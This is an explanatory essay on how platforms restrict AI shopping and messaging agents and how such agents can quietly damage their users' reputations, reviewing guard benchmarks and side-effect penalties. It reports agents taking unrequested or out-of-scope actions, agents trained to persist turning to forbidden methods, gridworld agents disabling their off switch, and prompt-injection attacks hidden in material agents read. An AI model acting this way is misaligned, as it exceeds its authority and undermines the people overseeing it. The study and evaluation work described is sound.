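eBay's user agreement already banned robots and "other automated means" of using the site without its permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, prints the old clause beside the one that took effect on 20 February 2026. The new clause adds examples: "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind most current agents) and any process that tries to place orders "without human review".

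An agent that waits for the user to approve each order is still an LLM-driven bot, and the last example is only one item in a list, though a user could easily read it as permission to use such an agent. Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, is more lenient. Its 2025 policy requires buy-for-me agents to include a human review step, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*.

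ConductAtlas' *eBay User Agreement* records that a newer version of eBay's agreement took effect on 28 June 2026. In November, Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) still described a ban on unauthorised buy-for-me agents.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), dated 30 May 2025, allow an agent to use the site if it gives its name in every request, answers truthfully when asked whether it is human, and stays away if Amazon has asked it to. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026) shows the same clause in force in July 2026. The clause allows Amazon to limit an agent's access but sets no specific penalty for the customer. Under other clauses, however, the customer accepts responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account or password", and Amazon may terminate accounts "in its sole discretion".

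Amazon has similar rules for people who sell in its store. Agents working in a seller's account must identify themselves, follow a new Agent Policy and stop if Amazon asks, according to Amazon's notice to sellers. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* notes that Amazon can restrict an agent's access but has not stated a threshold or process for doing so. Sellers therefore do not know how much their agents can safely do.

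X's *Automation rules* (updated April 2026) are more explicit about penalties. Users are "ultimately responsible" for what connected applications do with their accounts, and if an application breaks the rules, X may hide the user's posts from search results or suspend the user. X may permanently suspend users for automation that bypasses its official API, the channel it provides for software. X gives scripting its website as an example, and its *Developer Agreement* also lists browser automation.

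If the designer asks a browser agent to answer the comments under her poster photos on X and to "like" the friendly ones, she could break three of X's rules. X bans automated likes, requires its written approval before anyone operates an AI bot that replies to posts, and prohibits automation that uses the website instead of the API.

LinkedIn's rule on prohibited software is broad too. *LinkedIn Account Restriction Explained*, a guide by the software vendor Datablist, says the rule covers automated activity by several kinds of outside tool, whether or not they run in the user's browser. The rule's breadth shows little about how likely a restriction is, and the guide has no verified figures on how many restrictions result from automation.

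### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched its AI assistant Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it twelve days later. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice about Amazon's Conditions of Use instead of the store.

Amazon gave three reasons for blocking Muse, Meta's AI shopping agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials". Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon was also worried that Muse could open account pages and order histories.

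Meta had already answered part of this in its launch announcement. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's assurance that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta says that it keeps the passwords in secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. Two days after the block, Search Engine Journal had found no evidence from Amazon for its suspicion and no independent check of Meta's description, so an outsider had no good way to tell which company was right. Amazon had the stronger argument on identification, because Meta's documentation gave Muse no name that a website could look for.

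Amazon complained only about Meta, but the contract in the notice was with the shopper. Search Engine Journal argues that this contract was Amazon's practical basis for a refusal after the August ruling for Perplexity. The coverage of the block mentions no closed accounts, and customers could still shop by hand.

### Other sites that turn agents away

Lists of companies that have shut out AI agents often include Delta and Yelp alongside Amazon. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, which relays a report by The Verge, says that Yelp admits only agents covered by its paid data licensing programme and that Delta does not let agents book flights. According to a later Engadget article, Delta said it had no integration that would let outside agents book through its website but didn't confirm that it deliberately blocked any, so it may simply not support them.

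Sites sometimes block agents by accident. Walmart has an agreement with Meta that lets the agent Muse shop on its site, but Walmart's checks that visitors are human interrupted Muse. Walmart told reporters that it had not intended this. The property site Zillow admits that its defences against data collection sometimes block agents it allows. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety testing firm EquiStamp, says in VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026) that agents set off safeguards built against programs that try to defraud or hack a site.

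A shop can also block agents without deciding to. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, changed its defaults so that new sites using it block agents on pages with advertisements unless the owner changes the setting. Users have reported that Muse and similar agents stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, which could be due to deliberate blocks or unintended ones like these.

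In each case, the designer sees only that the paper hasn't been ordered. This can still damage her standing if the paper was for a client's rush job and she learns of the failure too late to buy it herself.

### Breaking a rule without knowing

eBay did tell its users about the February change. It posted the new agreement on 20 January, gave existing users a month, and sent them an email. But the summary in the email, which Morton reproduces, described an update to eBay's "anti-scraping prohibition" to make clear that it covered bots used for AI. Scraping means collecting data from a site in bulk. A person who had let an agent buy her a second-hand lamp could read that sentence and reasonably think it had nothing to do with her.

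Amazon reserves the right to change its conditions at any time, so an agent that complied when a customer connected it may later break the rules. Even if the conditions stay the same, she can't always tell whether she is complying, because the agent's maker decides whether it identifies itself, and any request from Amazon to stay away goes to the maker. A Muse user who read all of the conditions in early September would not have learned from them that Amazon wanted Meta to stay out of its store.

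An agent can also accept terms for its user. If the retailer shows an updated agreement at checkout, the agent may click "I agree" to complete her ink order, and she is probably bound by terms she hasn't read. A more cautious agent could show her the agreement first, but she might well approve it without reading it, as most people do when they shop for themselves.

Changes to the agent itself can also cause trouble. X tells developers that signing in to an app does not mean a user has agreed to automated actions in her name, and that they must get her consent again if they substantially change what the app does. This rule is sensible, but it protects her only if the developer follows it, and X holds her responsible for her account either way.

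Asking an AI for advice doesn't protect a user from being banned. In *WARNING*, a March 2026 post on Google's developer forum, Erik_Benson says that Google's assistant Gemini suggested an outside tool for use with Antigravity, Google's coding app, and walked him through the setup. He says the tool didn't work, he stopped using it, and by the next day his account was banned. Another user replied that Erik_Benson, not Gemini, had agreed to the terms, which is correct as far as the contract goes. But if his story is accurate, Google had weak grounds for saying he should have known better.

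### Google and the Antigravity accounts

The dispute in that thread was about how people connected outside software to Google's service. Some had used their Antigravity logins to sign in to OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Boyd and Luo used. A reply to Erik_Benson quotes terms under which this is a violation and may be grounds for "suspension or termination of your account". The terms list OpenClaw as an example.

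Another participant claimed that a huge number of people had lost access over OpenClaw, and asked whether a single piece of code downloaded from the internet would also count as third-party software. These users gave no figures, and it is unclear from their statements whether people lost only Antigravity or their whole Google accounts, which would be a much greater loss for anyone whose email is with Google. The alleged breach was the connection itself, with no suggestion that the agents had annoyed anybody or bought anything.

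In the case that drew the most attention, a developer identified in reports only as Noah complained on X in late November 2026 that Google had suspended his account. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replied that the account was back. TechRadar's *I'm not risking my Gmail account* describes the suspension as one of many affecting developers who believed they had triggered safety filters while experimenting with Google's AI tools. Reddit users most often suspected that connecting a Gemini subscription to outside software was the cause.

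Google gave a different explanation on 30 November, in a statement that NDTV Profit prints in full. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts had produced a false positive. It also said the suspension had nothing to do with Gemini, Antigravity or any use of AI.

Outsiders can't check Google's explanation, but it is plausible, and Google had little to gain from inventing its own error. The case should therefore not count as a loss caused by an agent. An agent signing in from a distant computer might trigger the same kind of system, but nothing in the coverage suggests that an agent was using Noah's account. Google's statement covers only his suspension, and the other developers in TechRadar's article may have lost access for other reasons.

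Google also said that it warns a user who misuses Gemini or Antigravity before disabling that service, and that the rest of the user's Google account stays open. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, announced on X that Google had revised Antigravity's terms so that a violation leads to suspension from Antigravity rather than from the whole account. His wording implies that the earlier terms allowed Google to suspend the whole account.

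This makes a penalty less likely to spread, but it could still happen. NDTV Profit notes that Google's broader policy on generative AI still allows it to restrict a user's Google account in certain circumstances after repeated violations. Google says it doesn't delete emails, photos or files while an account is temporarily locked. Unanswered email would worry the designer more than her files, because a client who wrote to her on the first day of a lock would get no reply and wouldn't know why.

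### Few confirmed bans of customers

Blocks on agents are well documented, but bans on the people who use them are much less so. No retailer appears to have confirmed that it closed a named customer's account because of a shopping agent. The closest evidence is a hedged remark by the IAPP that Amazon "apparently" suspended some customers' accounts during its dispute with Perplexity before reversing course. VirasoroVirtual also relays anonymous Reddit complaints that Google cited "suspicious activity" when it blocked accounts people had used with Muse.

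Retailers have a good reason not to ban customers for using shopping agents. A shop that can recognise an agent can block it and keep the customer, whereas closing her account would end her purchases too. X has less to lose from suspending a user who pays it nothing, and a marketplace can replace one small seller of posters with another. The designer therefore probably risks more when her agent posts or sells for her than when it buys.

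Confirmed cases would be scarce even if bans were fairly common, because a customer whose account is closed for "suspicious activity" may never learn whether her agent was the cause, and the retailer may not answer a journalist's questions about an individual account.

### Whether sites should let agents in

The platforms' strongest argument is about fraud. A retailer can't easily distinguish the designer's agent from software run by a criminal who has her password, and the National Law Review's update warns that fraud rings could use agents to multiply purchases and refund claims. Honest customers bear some of the losses through higher prices and stricter return policies. In a statement quoted in CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay also says that its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it apply usage limits.

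Fairness between buyers is a related concern. MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* (2026) explains that bots could outpace human buyers or scalp scarce goods, buying them up to resell at a profit. A collector who checks a listing every evening will probably lose the item to software that checks it every second.

Retailers also have to deal with mistakes made by agents they neither built nor chose. If an agent orders the wrong printer, for example, the retailer handles the return and the customer's complaint. Amazon wants outside applications that buy for its customers to "operate openly" and to respect a company's decision not to take part. Most people would expect roughly the same of a courier or cleaning firm that wanted to work in their building.

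Critics most often cite advertising as Amazon's motive for blocking agents. Amazon earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to GeekWire figures cited by Search Engine Journal, and that business depends on people looking at its pages. Amazon is acting in its own interest, but others share that interest. A designer who pays to promote her posters gets little for her money if an agent skips the advertisement. Yelp has to pay to run a site full of reviews, and an agent that reads them without looking at the advertisements contributes nothing unless its maker buys a licence.

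Agent makers reply that customers send these agents. According to VirasoroVirtual, Meta holds that a business that refuses a personal agent refuses the customer behind it. Perplexity compares its agent to an employee and accuses Amazon of not believing in people's right to have an assistant. A shop would not turn away a human assistant for buying from a list and ignoring the posters in the window.

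The case for allowing shopping agents is stronger for people who find websites hard to use. Somebody who can't control a mouse, or who gets lost on a crowded page, may need an agent to shop without help from a relative. A general ban on automated access takes away that independence, which matters much more than a few minutes' convenience.

The other main argument is about competition. An independent agent could compare Amazon's price with those of ten other shops, which Amazon has little reason to encourage. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites. Morton reports that small businesses complained that Amazon used their product data for Buy for Me without their consent. Amazon responds that the agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out. eBay launched its own shopping agent in May 2025, and its instructions to automated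 visitors bar every agent except Google's shopping bot from customers' carts.

The security arguments are good reasons to make agents identify themselves, limit their speed and ask the customer to confirm a purchase, but weaker reasons to refuse an agent that meets these conditions. On 22 September 2026 Amazon's robots.txt file, which sets out where automated visitors may go, barred 99 named agents from the whole site, including Google's shopping agent. An agent that gave its name honestly was therefore likely to be refused, and commercial interest seems to explain that part of the policy better than security does. Meta's decision to launch Muse without a recognisable name is still hard to defend, because it put users in breach of Amazon's conditions whenever they used Muse to shop there.

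Meta has since negotiated agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let Muse buy from their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents generally. Such agreements protect users better than arguments about users' rights, but large companies are best placed to get them. Someone who runs a free, open-source agent on their own computer may have nobody to sign one for them.

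## Why the damage does not show when the agent acts

When Amazon turned Muse away, shoppers saw a notice and knew at once that something had gone wrong. An agent's user seldom gets such a prompt sign of damage to her standing. The designer's agent can lose her a client and still end the day with a list of completed tasks. Four premises explain how:

1. After each action, the agent learns about the task: the email went out, the shop accepted the order, no error came back.
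2. Standing exists in other people's minds and in platforms' records, and the agent can see neither.
3. Signs of damage arrive late or never, because annoyed people usually go quiet instead of complaining.
4. Each action does little harm, and how much depends on who is on the receiving end and what happened before.

If these claims hold, an agent that judges each action separately by its immediate results will underestimate the damage to its user. A program that checks each action before it goes out will underestimate it too, as will the designer if she skims the log in the evening.

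### A third reminder

Suppose an architect owes the designer $900 for a brochure. Her agent emails him polite reminders one, two and three weeks after the due date. The mail server accepts all three, and he pays the day after the third. From its own records, the agent would conclude that the third reminder worked.

But the architect had told the designer over coffee in the spring that his accountant pays every bill on the last working day of the month, and she had said that was fine. He would have paid on that day anyway. After the third email he thinks she has forgotten the conversation or doesn't trust him, but he doesn't mention it. In the autumn he gives his next brochure to somebody else. She may never learn about that brochure, and if she does, she has no reason to connect losing it with an email from months ago.

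The same three emails would probably have done no harm if the agent had sent them to a chain of shops, whose accounts department gets hundreds of these emails and expects a third reminder. Someone who read only the emails couldn't tell which client was about to leave.

Even if the agent reliably learned of every departure, it wouldn't learn much from them, because one designer has too few clients. Suppose a third reminder drives away 3 per cent of the clients who get one, and each client is worth $3,000 a year to her. (Both numbers are invented.) Each third reminder then costs her $90 a year on average. But if fifteen clients get one, there is a 63 per cent chance that nobody leaves, and the reminders will seem to have cost nothing.

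### What a success message covers

*AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren et al., 2026) describes a constructed case in which a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei through the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The agent searches the user's contacts and finds three people with that name: a coworker, a college classmate and a gym trainer. It reasons that people most often send money to coworkers, pays the coworker and receives a message that the payment succeeded. It then reports that there is nothing more to do.

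The success message correctly reported that a payment had gone through, but it didn't show whether the money had gone to the right Zhang Wei. If the user meant her classmate, her colleague is now puzzled and her classmate thinks she forgot him. She can probably get the money back by asking, but that will be a little embarrassing.

An agent sometimes learns that it has damaged a person's standing, because a recipient replies angrily or a platform sends a warning. But a platform that keeps a hidden score may close the account without warning.

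### Why annoyed people go quiet

The architect has several reasons to keep his annoyance to himself. Complaining about one email seems petty and would make the next meeting awkward. If he can easily find another designer, he gains little by helping this one improve. He may answer her more slowly and think of someone else first when a job comes up, without ever having decided to.

Silence is also hard to interpret. A client who doesn't answer may be on holiday, may have missed the email or may be fed up, and the agent sees no reply in each case. If it assumes the client hasn't read the message, it will send another, so the people it has already annoyed will tend to get the most email.

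Training can make this worse. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents left alone in a simulated workplace, notes that persistence makes long-running agents useful but can amplify unwanted behaviour. It cites an incident in which agents trained to persist rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve and increasingly turned to forbidden methods. Collecting an invoice that a client has decided not to pay is such a task, at least for an agent that can only send emails.

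The premise that people stay silent rests more on everyday experience than on data about agents, and it doesn't hold for everyone. Usman, who came for the CA$15 keyboard, gave the seller a negative rating after his wasted trip. This took almost no effort, and he had no relationship to protect. At the other extreme, a girlfriend who wakes up to a batch of automated messages will ask about them. People are probably most likely to keep quiet when they know someone too well to be rude but not well enough to bother raising the problem, and many of the designer's clients are in that position.

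The agent can also miss a complaint. The architect might complain to the designer at a party, where the agent can't hear him, or by email, where the agent might misunderstand him. In another constructed case from Liu and colleagues, an agent collecting opinions about a company finds a customer who calls its latest update "fantastic" and then remarks that he is paying more for fewer features. The agent takes the sarcasm for praise and recommends buying the shares. A strong current model would probably notice sarcasm that obvious, but people who want to stay polite usually complain more subtly.

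### Whether the agent could predict the offence

This would matter little if the agent could predict what would offend people. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing, including many complaints about pushy emails, and can easily explain why a third reminder might irritate a regular client. A human assistant can't know what the architect is thinking either, but a good one seldom offends clients because she anticipates their reactions.

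This objection is right about general norms. An agent needs no feedback to know that it shouldn't insult a client or text him 500 times. In many of the spectacular cases reported earlier, agents broke such norms, and these cases should become rarer as models get better at applying what they know.

The agent can't decide from social norms alone whether to send the third reminder, because people dislike being chased for money but also expect a business to chase its invoices. To choose well, it would need to know that this client had an agreement with the designer about when he pays.

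The agent may know the written part of the history very well. It can search six years of email in seconds and might find that the architect has always paid at the end of the month, which the designer may have forgotten. A new human assistant would know much less in her first week, but she would soon overhear phone calls, meet clients and notice which ones frustrate the designer. The agent knows about the coffee in the spring only if somebody wrote it down.

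Zhang and Jiang (2026) make a similar point in *Owner-Harm* about agents that harm the people or organisations deploying them. Whether an action is harmful can depend on whose agent performs it. Forwarding an email to the same outside address is fine for an owner who trusts that address and harmful for one who doesn't. They argue that a checking program needs information about what belongs to the owner, whom she trusts with it and what she has authorised. Without this information, the program will miss some harmful actions however well it analyses the text.

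They recommend that tests supply these facts in a structured file, which they call an "owner context manifest". Such a file could stop the designer's agent from sending one client's quote to another. It would help less with the reminder, because the missing fact is how patient the architect currently feels, which the designer couldn't reliably fill in herself.

Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programming agents take unapproved steps during harmless tasks. It notes that when the prompt spells out the permitted scope, an agent can match its behaviour to that sentence without working out the limits for itself. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports figures from roughly 7,500 runs of what appears to be the same benchmark. When the researchers removed the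 sentence about scope, the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent.

The model presumably had the same general knowledge with and without the sentence, so knowledge alone didn't keep it within bounds. Writing code is different from writing to clients, and the agent did stay within bounds in more than four fifths of the runs. But the designer's dealings with clients are much more like the version without the sentence, because a client's limits aren't written into the task.

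### What a guard can catch

A guard is a program that inspects an agent's actions and blocks or flags the harmful ones. Zhang and Jiang tested a guard called Nous on two existing benchmarks. Nous combines 46 fixed rules, a filter that lets trivial actions through, a language model that judges the rest, and six final checks on files and sequences of actions. The first benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of requests for help with acts such as cybercrime and harassment. In the second, AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing ordinary work in banking, travel, office software or the messaging service Slack.

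They also tried a plain classifier, an off-the-shelf language model that they simply asked whether an action might harm the user.

| What did the checking | Harmful AgentHarm cases caught | AgentDojo attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nous, all layers | 100% (176 of 176) | 14.8% (4 of 27) |
| Plain classifier | 62.7% | 59.3% (16 of 27) |
| Plain classifier, shown only the tool and its settings | 30.0% | 8.3% |

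Nous did badly on AgentDojo mostly because its fixed rules fitted AgentHarm too closely. The rules were based on signs such as malicious file paths and dangerous system commands. The AgentDojo attacks used everyday functions for sending money or email and changing a calendar. Such requests look legitimate unless the guard can check them against what the user asked for. An email that loses the designer a client would look just as ordinary.

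Three of the 27 attacks threatened the owner's reputation, for example by sending a phishing message through Slack, and Nous stopped none of them. Three attacks are too few to show much about reputational harm in general. A guard that stopped half of all such attacks would still miss three in a row one time in eight. Even the overall figure of 14.8 per cent is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.9 to 32.5.

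The plain classifier's steady results suggest that judging a request by its meaning works better in unfamiliar situations than applying a list of rules. But the comparison favours the classifier, because on AgentDojo the researchers showed it a description of the attacker's planted instruction instead of the agent's action. An instruction to send out a phishing link is plainly suspicious, while the resulting message may look like any other. The classifier also raised false alarms on about 16 per cent of AgentHarm's harmless cases. At that rate, it would hold up roughly one in six of the designer's ordinary emails.

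The last row of the table is the closest to a test of judging an action by itself. It fits the argument, because the classifier missed nearly everything on AgentDojo without the surrounding task. But it is also the weakest evidence in the table, because it comes from a pilot with 15 AgentHarm cases and 12 AgentDojo tasks, while the row above it covers the full sets. Also, 30 per cent of 15 cases is 4.5, so at least one of the published figures needs explaining.

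Zhang and Jiang expected Nous to catch more attacks once they added the user's goal to its input, but its detection rate on the 12 tasks was only 8.3 per cent. They think a guard has to compare the request with the action step by step, and that adding the goal as extra text is not enough, but the pilot is too small to establish this.

The two researchers then built their own benchmark of 300 harmful and 150 harmless scenarios, and the guard, Nous, caught 85.3 per cent of the harmful ones. One of them wrote and labelled the scenarios after tuning the guard, and they describe the result as diagnostic, not as validation. The eight categories include leaked credentials, destroyed files and actions taken without the required confirmation, but none covers a client losing patience.

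Unlike the AgentDojo attacks, the architect's reminders involve no attacker. An honest mistake leaves no planted instruction for a guard to find, so guards may do even worse with the designer's problem than these figures suggest. Researchers could build a test of honest mistakes from the same banking and email tools.

### Harm that has to appear in the transcript

Researchers have tried to give harm to relationships a category of its own. ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark that ran agents in a sandbox simulated by a language model, already included reputational damage in its list of risks. Liu and colleagues go further by including "Reputational & Interpersonal Harm" among their ten kinds of real-world harm. It covers damage to an individual's or organisation's reputation, trustworthiness or social relationships. The definition doesn't separate harm to the user from harm to others, so an agent that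 smears a stranger would get the same label as one that loses its user a friend.

The AgentDoG guard reads the full transcript of an agent's work, classifies it as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, labels the type of harm. The best version labelled the harm correctly in 59.2 per cent of unsafe transcripts, compared with 38.0 per cent for the best general-purpose model. These figures combine all ten types of harm, so they don't show how well the guard identifies damage to relationships.

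*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a harder version of the same test, followed in April 2026. It contains 1,000 synthetic transcripts, and in some of them an early, innocent-looking step causes trouble only several turns later. The three reminders present the same difficulty, which *RePolicy* (2026) describes as a failure that may emerge "only after several individually plausible actions". One version of AgentDoG had correctly classified 92.8 per cent of the earlier transcripts as safe or unsafe, but it correctly classified only 64.0 per cent of the new ones. It identified the right harm in 40.6 per cent of the new set's unsafe cases, compared with 30.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

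People were much better than the models at identifying the harm in unsafe transcripts. Three graduate students who labelled 50 of these transcripts agreed with the official harm label 84.7 per cent of the time on average. The models did better with concrete harms, such as lost money or exposed data, than with diffuse ones. None of the four models that Li and colleagues examined in detail identified psychological and emotional harm in more than 16 per cent of the cases where it was the main harm.

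Delay alone doesn't seem to stop a good model from recognising unsafe behaviour. On the transcripts built around a delayed trigger, GPT-5.4 was right 96 per cent of the time about whether the agent had behaved unsafely, although across the whole benchmark nearly a third of the transcripts it called unsafe were safe. But those delayed-trigger transcripts contained everything it needed. Even a model that can connect step two of a transcript with step nine can't connect an email in May with a brochure sent to someone else in October unless its input mentions the brochure.

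Researchers build these tests in a way that makes such cases hard to include. Liu and colleagues accepted a transcript as unsafe only if the harm, or a clear path to it, was observable in the steps after the risk appeared. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, because without it the labels would be guesswork, but it excludes the case of the architect, who paid his bill and said nothing. Each ATBench transcript also gets only one main harm label, so an annotator would probably file the payment to the wrong Zhang Wei under financial harm and leave out the embarrassment.

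The version of the test most relevant to the designer covers OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind several of the message incidents. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds categories for messages sent to the wrong channel and for confusion over who sent an instruction, and puts more weight on reputational harm. AgentDoG judged 87.2 per cent of these transcripts correctly. A guard that accurate might well have caught the pairing requests that one user's agent sent his girlfriend overnight, since the agent's own actions showed the error plainly.

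### Tests of unrequested actions

Actions that nobody asked an agent to take can look harmless at the time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the day's stated goals, such as calling the airport when nobody had requested a call, or reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both could pass for good service. A supervisor who saw only the call to the airport might be pleased with it, and one call would do no harm. But if an agent made unrequested calls to a small hotel before every trip, the receptionist might get annoyed.

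Users do notice some of this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies delegation failures and counts 498 cases (7.5 per cent) in which the agent acted outside the intended scope of its task. In another 276 (4.2 per cent), it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. The examples include users' accounts of what they had wanted, and a user can only describe a failure she knows about. She is more likely to notice that the agent rewrote her document than that it wrote to a supplier in a tone he disliked.

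*Unfinished-Bench* is closer to the designer's situation, because its agents work among simulated colleagues with email and chat after the user has handed over the task and left. Each scenario has three versions: the user states a rule, the rule appears only in an internal document, or there is no rule. This shows whether an agent respects a limit it has to find for itself. But the benchmark tests for broken rules, so it would not flag the third reminder, which no rule forbade.

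Tests like these depend on complete records. *Overeager Coding Agents* requires researchers to log every channel through which an agent could do something out of scope, since they can't count an action they don't observe. They can log files and network connections, but to measure damage to the designer's reputation they would also need a record of what each of her clients thinks of her.

None of these tests tracks a relationship or an account over months. A simulation could do this with few resources by giving each simulated client a limited amount of patience, hidden from the agent, and having the client leave when it runs out. But the researchers would have to decide how much patience a third reminder uses up, and nobody has measured that in real clients.

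## Penalising an agent for the options it takes away from its user

The designer can't list in advance everything her agent shouldn't do to her clients. Researchers who study side effects have a general alternative, which is to reward an agent for its task and subtract a penalty for changing what can still be achieved afterwards. An email that gets an invoice paid but leaves the client unlikely to answer again would then score lower than one that gets it paid and keeps the client friendly.

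### What the task leaves out

The approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over, and it may cause a lot of disruption for a tiny gain in speed. An engineer could subtract points for broken vases, but she would then have to do the same for damaged walls and shorted sockets, and she would never finish the list.

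They expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The same is true of the designer's mailbox. After years of work, most of her clients like her, so a careless change is more likely to hurt her than to help.

The penalty has to allow some lasting changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent can walk around a vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore multiply the penalty by a weight and subtract it from the task reward. With a suitable weight, the agent won't break a vase to save a few steps but will still break eggs to make an omelette. Collecting a debt is more like making an omelette, since almost any reminder irritates the debtor a little.

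### The choice of baseline

The penalty compares the result of the agent's action with a *baseline*, a state in which the agent hasn't caused the change. Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind showed that a badly chosen baseline leads to strange behaviour. They used gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves around a small grid one square at a time.

If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Some agents took the sushi off the belt because letting the customer eat it would have permanently changed their surroundings. The designer's agent might likewise pester a retiring client to stay.

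The obvious fix is to use what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline, the same comparison that defines damage to standing. But this baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. In another gridworld, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. Some collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because an intact vase kept counting as a departure from the baseline. An agent that had won back a lost client for its user could have a similar reason to drive the client away again.

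*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed *stepwise inaction*, which avoided both problems in these tests. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing at that step only, so each change counts once. To catch delayed harm, the agent also has to predict what would happen if it did nothing for a while after either choice.

### Reachable states and attainable goals

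The agent also needs a measure of how much it has changed its environment. A simple measure is whether it can still return to the baseline, but under that measure breaking one vase incurs the maximum penalty and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*. The agent estimates how easily it could still reach each possible state of the environment, and the penalty is the average reduction in reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. The exact calculation is practical only in tiny environments, because it covers every pair of states.

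*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The engineer gives the agent a set of goals besides its task, and the agent estimates how well it could still achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues restate the measure as an average, which gives this formula:

*adjusted reward = task reward − weight × average absolute change in the ability to achieve the other goals*

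"Absolute" means that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues add up the changes and divide the sum by the agent's total ability if it did nothing, so a weight of 4 means something different in their version.

Surprisingly, the other goals can be random. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough to make an agent careful in their gridworlds. They explain that abilities tend to be lost together. A broken machine, for example, interferes with most things a factory might make with it. Similarly, losing the marketplace account would interfere with almost anything the designer might want to do as a seller, so her agent wouldn't need information about which of those plans matters most to her.

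### A follow-up email

Suppose the agent is considering a follow-up email to a poster buyer who hasn't paid. The email is worth 0.45 to the task, and doing nothing scores zero. The agent has two other goals: getting a reply from this buyer later and keeping the marketplace account usable. It estimates that the email would lower the chance of a later reply from 0.80 to 0.60. The buyer might also report the email, which would lower the chance of keeping the account usable from 0.99 to 0.94. The weight is 4. (All the numbers are invented.)

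| | The agent models both risks | The agent doesn't model account risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a reply | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Change in the chance of a usable account | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average change | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Penalty | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted reward | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Decision | Don't send | Send |

The email is equally risky in both columns. The agent sends it in the second only because it doesn't know that a complaint could affect the account, so the penalty protects only against losses the agent can predict. A rough prediction would have been enough, because with these numbers the agent holds back if it expects the chance of a usable account to fall by at least 0.025, half the true drop.

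A higher weight can sometimes make up for the missing knowledge. With a weight above 4.5, even the second agent withholds the email, but it also withholds others that were worth sending. No weight helps with an email that endangers only the account, because an agent that expects no change multiplies the weight by zero.

Random goals don't solve this problem either. They help an agent that doesn't know what its user values, but the agent still has to know what its actions will do. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested had a perfect model of their gridworld. The one that learned without a model practised for 6,000 rounds and still failed a test in which the harm arrived after a delay. The architect who quietly takes his next brochure elsewhere months later is a much harder case. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) lists learning to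 avoid side effects in partly observable settings as an open question.

### Gains, silence and small losses

AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so it can discourage kind acts. If a thank-you note raised the chance of a later reply from 0.80 to 0.90, the average change over the two goals would be 0.05 and the penalty 0.20, so an agent that valued the note at 0.15 wouldn't send it.

Turner and colleagues counted gains so that the penalty would discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If an agent expects somebody to switch it off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve any goal, so disabling the switch counts as a huge gain. In their tests, agents whose penalties counted only losses disabled the switch. The designer might face a mild version of this problem if her agent tried to talk her out of withdrawing its access to her mailbox. A sensible compromise would be to count both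 gains and losses in the agent's own access, but only losses in a client's willingness to reply. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula allows this sort of choice, though they warn that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

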